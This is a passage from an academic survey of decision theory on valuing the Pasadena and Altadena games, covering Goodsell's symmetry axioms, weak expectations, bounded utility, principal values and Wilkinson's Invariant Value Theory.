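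Meacham's positive argument is that only probabilities and payoffs could matter to someone who wants as much money as possible. Goodsell's dissertation adds a supporting case, in which a player chooses between a St. Petersburg game and the same game with a spare fair coin used for the first toss. A player who chooses the original game never sees the spare coin tossed, but subtracting the payoffs state by state requires knowing how it would have landed. The difference is zero in every state if the spare coin would have landed the same way as the original, and has no expectation if it would have landed independently. It seems odd for the choice to depend on what an untossed coin would have done. The choice between the Altadena and Pasadena games on separate coins is similar, since a player who picks one game may never learn how the other coin would have landed.

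Goodsell also sees an advantage in the state-by-state rule. It lets a person ignore any background gamble that both options share, because adding the same payoffs to both sides can't change the ranking. Stochastic equivalence conflicts with this. It makes H and P equally good, but if the player already owes the payoff of P, the choice is between H − P and nothing, and a theory that keeps stochastic equivalence may rank one above the other.

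### Prices from symmetry

In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell treats a gamble as nothing more than a list of payoffs and probabilities, which builds in stochastic equivalence. The axioms are total ordering and independence, as before, together with stochastic dominance and the expected value rule for gambles with finitely many payoffs. Goodsell then adds two symmetry principles:

- Adding the same amount to every payoff of two gambles, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change which gamble is better.
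- Multiplying every payoff by −1 reverses the ranking.

The first principle concerns gambles with different payoffs, so it doesn't follow trivially from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit. Changing the zero or unit only redescribes the same payoffs, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit redescribes the same temperatures. Goodsell proves that the other axioms don't imply either symmetry principle, and that the whole set is consistent.

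To apply the principles to the Altadena game, suppose a ticket gives an even chance of the Pasadena game or its mirror image, which reverses the sign of every payoff. Multiplying the ticket's payoffs by −1 leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the reversed ticket is the same ticket. If the ticket were better than nothing, its reversal would be worse than nothing, so it must be exactly as good as nothing. If the Altadena game then replaces the Pasadena game on the ticket and the mirror image stays the same, the result is a symmetric ticket with 50 cents added to every payoff, so it is worth 50 cents. Since a 1/2 chance of the better game has added 50 cents, the Altadena game is worth exactly a dollar more than the Pasadena game.

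The same reasoning lets us move a bonus from one part of a gamble to another without changing the gamble's value, as long as we adjust the bonus's size for the probability. By repeating this, Goodsell derives Colyvan's relative expectation theory for gambles whose payoffs differ by finitely many amounts. A continuity axiom extends the result to infinitely many amounts. Under this axiom, if a sequence of gambles gets closer and closer to a limit, and each is at least as good as some fixed gamble, the limit is too. Goodsell's version of the theory lets us pair the payoffs of two gambles in any way that gives their difference an expectation, so it also applies to games that use separate coins.

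The axioms even imply a value for the Pasadena game. Goodsell compares it with Highland Park, a slightly worse game with larger losses.

| First head on toss | Pasadena payoff | Highland Park payoff | Highland Park payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −4 | −16/3 | −1/3 |
| 5 | 32/5 | 32/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | −32/3 | −64/5 | −1/5 |

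The extra losses, weighted by probability, are 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …, which add up to ln 2 in any order. The Pasadena game is therefore worth ln 2 more than Highland Park. We still have to show that Highland Park is worth zero. We can't do this by cancelling the terms of the last column in pairs, because that would favor one order of adding over others.

Goodsell instead uses the fact that each loss is twice as large as the win before it and half as likely. The wins alone make up a game, Q, that pays $2 with probability 3/4, $8/3 with probability 3/16, and so on. Highland Park is a 2/3 chance of playing Q and a 1/3 chance of losing double what Q pays. If double or nothing on Q is a fair bet, the 2/3 chance of Q is as good as a 1/3 chance of winning double what Q pays and a 1/3 chance of nothing. The doubled wins then match the doubled losses in size and probability, so Highland Park is worth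 nothing.

Double or nothing was not a fair bet on the St. Petersburg game, so its fairness for Q needs a proof. Two rounds of it turn Q into a 1/4 chance of four times what Q pays. The relative expectation of this gamble over Q is well defined and equals 0, so two rounds leave the value unchanged. If one round made Q better, then by the stretching principle and independence a second round would make it better again, so two rounds would raise the value. Similarly, if one round made Q worse, two rounds would lower the value. So one round is also fair.

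The Pasadena game is therefore worth ln 2, or about 69 cents, and the Altadena game 1 + ln 2, or about $1.69. These values match the toss-by-toss totals, although the proof does not depend on the toss order being the right one. The principles also imply a value for the alternating St. Petersburg game, which Baker considered a genuine paradox. If its first payoff is a $2 win, the game is a 1/2 chance of $2 and a 1/2 chance of the whole game multiplied by −2. If the game were worth more than 50 cents, the multiplied game would be worth less than −$1, and the two chances together would be worth less than 50 cents, which is a contradiction. A value below 50 cents leads to a similar contradiction, so the game is worth 50 cents.

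Goodsell's principles also imply a different answer from Meacham's to the nickel-and-dime problem. By the mirror-image argument, H − P is worth exactly $1, even though H and P are equally good. T − P is also worth $1, which fits the $2 that H + T − 2P pays in every state. Coherent Indifference is false on this theory, but every gamble is still comparable with every other.

Critics can reject these results at several points. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, together with Lauwers and Vallentyne, would deny that probabilities and payoffs are all that matter. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, proposes a theory that ranks gambles that earlier extensions of expected value leave unranked, but it violates independence. Wilkinson defends the theory by proving that keeping independence for all gambles means giving up other principles that, taken together, are no less appealing. Meacham's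 position conflicts with the axiom that any two gambles are comparable. Goodsell holds that an even chance of a St. Petersburg game or its mirror image is exactly as good as nothing, but on Meacham's theory the comparison is undefined. Without the comparability axiom, the proof that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2 fails, but stochastic dominance still ranks the Altadena game above it, whichever coins the games use.

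## Valuing each game by its long-run average: weak expectations

Goodsell's price of ln 2 for the Pasadena game depends on contested axioms. The average payoff over many plays also tends toward ln 2. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) suggested that this long-run average constrains what a single play is worth, even though the game has no expectation.

### Two laws of large numbers

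Suppose someone keeps repeating the bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails, which has an expected value of $3. By the strong law of large numbers, the running average of the payoffs converges to $3 with probability 1. This means that for any margin, such as one cent, after some play the average stays within that margin of $3 forever.

The weak law concerns the average after a number of plays chosen in advance. If that number is large enough, the average will very probably be within a cent of $3. Choosing a larger number can bring that probability as close to 1 as the player likes, but the weak law doesn't rule out the average moving away from $3 later.

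Both laws start from a gamble that has an expectation. Easwaran's idea was to turn the weak law around and use the average to define a value. If S_N is the total payoff of N independent plays, the weak expectation of the gamble is the number μ for which

P(|S_N/N − μ| ≥ δ) → 0 as N grows, for every margin δ > 0.

The strong law of large numbers can't be used to define a value for gambles without a finite expectation, because their average payoffs don't converge to a finite number with probability 1. When a gamble has an ordinary expectation, its weak expectation is the same number.

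### Checking the two games

Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, the working paper behind their 2016 article, take an exact test from probability textbooks. A gamble with payoff X has a finite weak expectation if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Thin tails.** The product x · P(|X| > x) tends to 0 as x grows.
- **Convergent truncated expectations.** Replace every payoff larger than x in absolute size with 0 and compute the ordinary expectation. As x grows, the result approaches a finite limit, which is the weak expectation.

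Thin tails prevent single payoffs from dominating the average. In N plays, the expected number of payoffs larger than N dollars in absolute value is N · P(|X| > N), and any one of them would move the average by more than a dollar. The thin-tail condition makes this expected number shrink to zero as N grows.

In the Pasadena game, the payoffs have absolute sizes 2, 2, 8/3, 4, 32/5 and so on. From n = 2 onwards, a payoff is larger in absolute size than 2^n/n only if the first head comes after toss n, which has probability 1/2^n. Multiplying x = 2^n/n by this probability gives 1/n. As x increases towards the next payoff size, the product rises but stays below 2/(n+1), so it tends to 0 as x grows.

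Since the absolute payoffs never get smaller from one toss to the next, raising the cap adds the payoffs in toss order. A cap of $2 gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, a cap of $3 gives 0.833, and a cap of $4 gives 0.583. These are the running totals of the alternating harmonic series, so the weak expectation is ln 2, or about 69 cents. The St. Petersburg game fails both conditions, because its product is 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 for every n and its truncated expectations grow without limit.

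The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game on every play, so its average over any number of plays is exactly a dollar higher. If the Pasadena average is within a cent of ln 2, the Altadena average on the same tosses is within a cent of 1 + ln 2, or about $1.69. A weak expectation depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs, so the Altadena game also ranks higher when the two games use separate coins. Relative expectations left open the choice between the Pasadena game and not playing. Under weak expectations, the Pasadena game is worth playing at any price below 69 cents.

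### An average that never settles

Easwaran also proved that, with probability 1, the Pasadena average eventually rises above any given value and eventually falls below any given value. Raising the average by a dollar at play one million takes a win of more than $1 million, which has a chance of about 1 in 25 million. At play k, the chance of a win large enough to raise the average by a dollar shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(k log k). The sum of these chances over all plays grows extremely slowly but without limit, and because the plays are independent, infinitely many such wins occur. The same is true of losses that lower the average by a dollar, and of payoffs that move it by $1,000.

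This is compatible with the weak expectation. After a very large number of plays fixed in advance, the average will probably be near 69 cents, but if play continues forever, the average will leave that neighborhood infinitely often.

The number of plays has to be very large. In a million plays, there is a 38% chance that at least one payoff exceeds $100,000 in absolute size, which alone is enough to move the average by 10 cents. It would take around 10^300 plays to reduce the chance of any single payoff moving the average that much to about 1%.

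### From many plays to one

Easwaran argues from repeated plays to the price of a single play. Someone who keeps buying the game for slightly more than its weak expectation will very probably end up behind, and someone who keeps paying slightly less will very probably end up ahead. Since the plays are independent and identical, Easwaran concludes that the weak expectation should also guide a single play. Easwaran put this forward tentatively, but Vallentyne and Lauwers find it compelling.

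Sprenger and Heesen object to the words "very probably." Treating the weak expectation as the right price, even for a long run of plays, requires ignoring the small probability that the average ends up somewhere else. People ignore small probabilities when they cross the street or board a plane, but the value of these games depends on their improbable outcomes, so a player who may ignore some of them can arrive at any price.

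Suppose a player of a single Pasadena game ignores every loss from toss 22 onwards. These losses have a total probability of about 1 in 3.1 million, but without them the game has infinite value, because the remaining wins still contribute 1/21 + 1/23 + 1/25 + … and nothing offsets them. Ignoring the wins from toss 21 onwards instead makes the game infinitely bad. By ignoring most later outcomes and keeping only selected wins or losses, the player can arrive at any finite price.

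Averaging over many plays doesn't help, because the average of N Pasadena games has no expectation either. Sprenger and Heesen apply the same cuts to this average, dropping either its lowest values or its highest. A defender could insist on ignoring equally large wins and losses. Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what needs proof, since it favors one way of ignoring outcomes just as Nover and Hájek's opponents favored one order of adding the terms.

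The objection weakens the case for the 69-cent price more than the case for the ranking of the two games. If both games use the same coin and the player ignores the same tosses in both, the Altadena game still pays a dollar more in every remaining state. That comparison doesn't require repetition, because the Altadena player is exactly N dollars ahead after N plays, even when N is one.

In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) objects to using the average over many plays to value a single play. He describes a modified Pasadena game for which the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of a single play, and concludes that nobody should use it for single plays without further information. For gambles with finitely many payoffs, the standard axioms support using ordinary expected values without any appeal to repetition, even if those values can look odd for a single play,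 such as an expected score of 3.5 on a die. The axioms don't give the Pasadena game that support, so unless one accepts further principles such as Goodsell's, the case for valuing it at 69 cents rests on a run of plays that nobody could complete.

### Bounded utility

Sprenger and Heesen's own solution drops the assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same. They give each agent a value function v, which turns money into utility. The function always rises with money, has no jumps, and stays between fixed limits. They defend the limits with Robert Aumann's argument that an agent with unbounded utility would stake a long and happy life on a 1 in 10^100 chance of something even better, which no rational agent would do.

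Both games then have an expected utility, and the Altadena game's is always higher because each of its payoffs is a dollar larger and so has a higher utility. Expected utility depends only on payoffs and probabilities, so this is also true when the games use different coins.

The price of a single play is the guaranteed sum that an agent considers exactly as good as playing once, and it now depends on the agent. The table compares two agents whose utilities stay between −1 and 1.

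| Value function | Pasadena, one play | Altadena, one play |
|---|---|---|
| x / (1 + \|x\|) | $0.29 | $0.47 |
| x / (100 + \|x\|) | $0.68 | $1.65 |

Sprenger and Heesen prove that such disagreements disappear if the agents instead receive the average payoff of many plays. For any gamble with a weak expectation μ, and any finite group of agents, each agent's price satisfies

v⁻¹(E[v(S_N/N)]) → μ as N grows.

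Suppose utility stays between −C and C. After enough plays, the average is close to μ with probability 1 − ε, so its utility is close to v(μ). The remaining cases can change the expected utility by at most 2Cε, which shrinks to zero with ε. Both agents in the table therefore value the average payoffs of the two games at about $0.69 and $1.69. Small probabilities become negligible because utility is bounded, so the agents don't have to choose which ones to ignore. Agents who agree about the average payoff may still disagree about the total.

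This explains well why 69 cents seems right to people who think about long runs. It is less satisfying as an answer to Nover and Hájek, because their payoffs are amounts of utility, and nobody could offer their game if utility is bounded. Sprenger and Heesen accept this, since they doubt that rational choice among such games makes sense if utility has no limit.

### Gambles without a weak expectation

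Bartha proved that some gambles like the Pasadena game don't have even a weak expectation. In one such gamble, the payoffs are 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, and the nth payoff has probability 1/(n(n+1)). The weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, as in the Pasadena game. But the chance of a payoff larger than N dollars in absolute size is 1/N, so x · P(|X| > x) doesn't tend to 0. In N plays, there is about a 63% chance that at least one payoff exceeds N dollars in absolute size, however large N is, so the average never becomes reliably close to any number. Adding a dollar to every payoff produces a clearly better gamble, but it has no weak expectation either, so weak expectations can't rank these two gambles, just as expected values couldn't rank the original games.

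Easwaran's *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) develops a stronger proposal that uses principal values. A gamble's principal value is the limit of its truncated expectations, whether or not its tails are thin. The gamble just described has a principal value of ln 2, and the version with an extra dollar has 1 + ln 2. Meacham notes that the proposal also gives the desired verdict on Bartha's example, the Arroyo game.

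Without thin tails, however, a principal value can disappear when every payoff rises by a dollar. Suppose a ticket gives an even chance of a St. Petersburg game or its mirror image. It pays plus or minus $2, $4, $8 and so on, and wins and losses of the same size are equally likely. Every truncated expectation is 0, so the principal value is 0. Adding a dollar changes the wins to $3, $5, $9 and so on, and the losses to $1, $3, $7 and so on. A cap of $1,024 includes the loss of $1,023 but excludes the win of $1,025, so the truncated expectation is 0.499. Raising the cap by one dollar includes the win, and the truncated expectation jumps to 0.999. The same jump occurs near every higher power of 2, so the truncated expectations have no limit.

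Easwaran therefore counts a principal value only if it is stable, meaning that adding any constant to every payoff shifts the value by that constant. Utility has no natural zero, so the choice of zero shouldn't determine whether a gamble has a value. The Pasadena game meets this condition because its tails are thin enough that payoffs near the cap contribute less and less as the cap rises. The St. Petersburg ticket does not meet it, so Easwaran's theory, unlike Goodsell's, does not assign it a value.

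### Averaging the difference

Lauwers and Vallentyne combine Easwaran's idea with Colyvan's. Like Colyvan, they take the difference between the two gambles' payoffs in each state, and then they use the weak expectation of that difference. If the Altadena and Pasadena games share a coin, the difference is always 1. If they use different coins, the difference has no ordinary expectation, but its average over many plays is the Altadena average minus the Pasadena average. Those averages are probably close to 1 + ln 2 and ln 2, so the average difference is probably close to 1. This gives Lauwers and Vallentyne, who reject stochastic dominance, another way to rank the Altadena game first when the coins are separate.

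Weak expectations also work for the slightly biased coin that made the area between the two payoff lines infinite in both directions. If the Altadena coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, the weak expectation of the difference between the games is about $1.002, so the bias changes the comparison by less than a cent.

Taking differences first also helps when neither gamble has a finite weak expectation, as with the Petrograd and St. Petersburg games played on the same coin. But if the gamble with payoffs 2, −3, 4, −5 and a copy that pays an extra dollar depend on independent chance events, the tails of their difference are again too heavy for it to have a weak expectation.

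Vallentyne and Lauwers also extend the approach to infinite values. In one of their examples, the player wins the square of the St. Petersburg prize on odd tosses and loses the Pasadena amount on even ones. The wins and the losses both have infinite weighted totals, so the gamble has no expectation. But the wins are so much larger that the average grows without bound with probability 1, so Vallentyne and Lauwers count the gamble as infinitely good.

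### Heavier tails and the value of the future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that gambles with undefined expectations may arise outside thought experiments. The argument applies to people who judge outcomes by adding up the value of all lives, whenever they occur, and risky options by their expected value. In Wilkinson's model of the distant future, life spreads into isolated clusters, such as groups of galaxies that drift too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total value depends on how long all the clusters last and on whether life in them is good or bad on average.

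Wilkinson represents this with a simpler distribution, the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. The positive and negative halves of its expectation are both infinite. A chance of playing the game, however small, passes this problem on to the whole prospect. One therefore doesn't have to believe the model, which Wilkinson calls very speculative, to end up without an expected value for the future. It is enough to give it some positive probability.

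Saving a life today, if it changes nothing later on, adds a fixed amount to every outcome of the Aquila game. Wilkinson notes that choosing whether to save the life is therefore like choosing between the Altadena and Pasadena games. Here, though, x · P(|X| > x) grows roughly in proportion to √x, so neither option has a weak expectation to compare. Relative expectations, in the version that matches payoffs by rank, still favor saving the life. But they can't compare two options that give humanity different chances of surviving to play the Aquila game.

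| Choice | Relative expectations | Weak expectations | Wilkinson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical prospects | Equal | No ranking | Equal |
| Adding a sure benefit | Ranks it higher | No ranking | Ranks it higher |
| Making good futures likelier than bad ones | Ranks it higher | No ranking | Ranks it higher |
| Changing the chance of survival | No ranking | No ranking | Gives a ranking |

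Wilkinson's proposal, Invariant Value Theory, lines up payoffs by rank, as Meacham does. It then cuts off an equal stretch ε at each end of the line, measures the area between the two options on what remains, and lets ε shrink to zero:

lim ∫ (a(x) − p(x)) dx, from x = ε to x = 1 − ε, as ε → 0.

If a(x) and p(x) are the Altadena and Pasadena payoffs, their difference is again 1 everywhere, so the area is 1 − 2ε, which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The Aquila game is symmetric, so its value against a sure payoff of 0 is 0, which is also its principal value.

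One might ask why the cuts at both ends should be equal, a question similar to Sprenger and Heesen's objection to ignoring wins and losses evenly. Wilkinson answers that every symmetric gamble is valued at its midpoint only if the cuts are equal, and that anyone drawn to expected value should want this. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that a symmetric gamble without an expectation is worth its midpoint. The theory also violates independence, and Wilkinson had already defended such violations in *Flummoxing expectations*.

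If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the theory implies that any increase in the chance of survival, however slight, outweighs any certain finite benefit. The increase adds an infinite amount to the comparison, much as a small chance of playing a St. Petersburg game is worth more than any sure sum. An extra dollar in every outcome therefore decides the ranking only when the prospects are otherwise the same. Wilkinson expects any genuine extension of expected value that can rank these options to rank them the same way.
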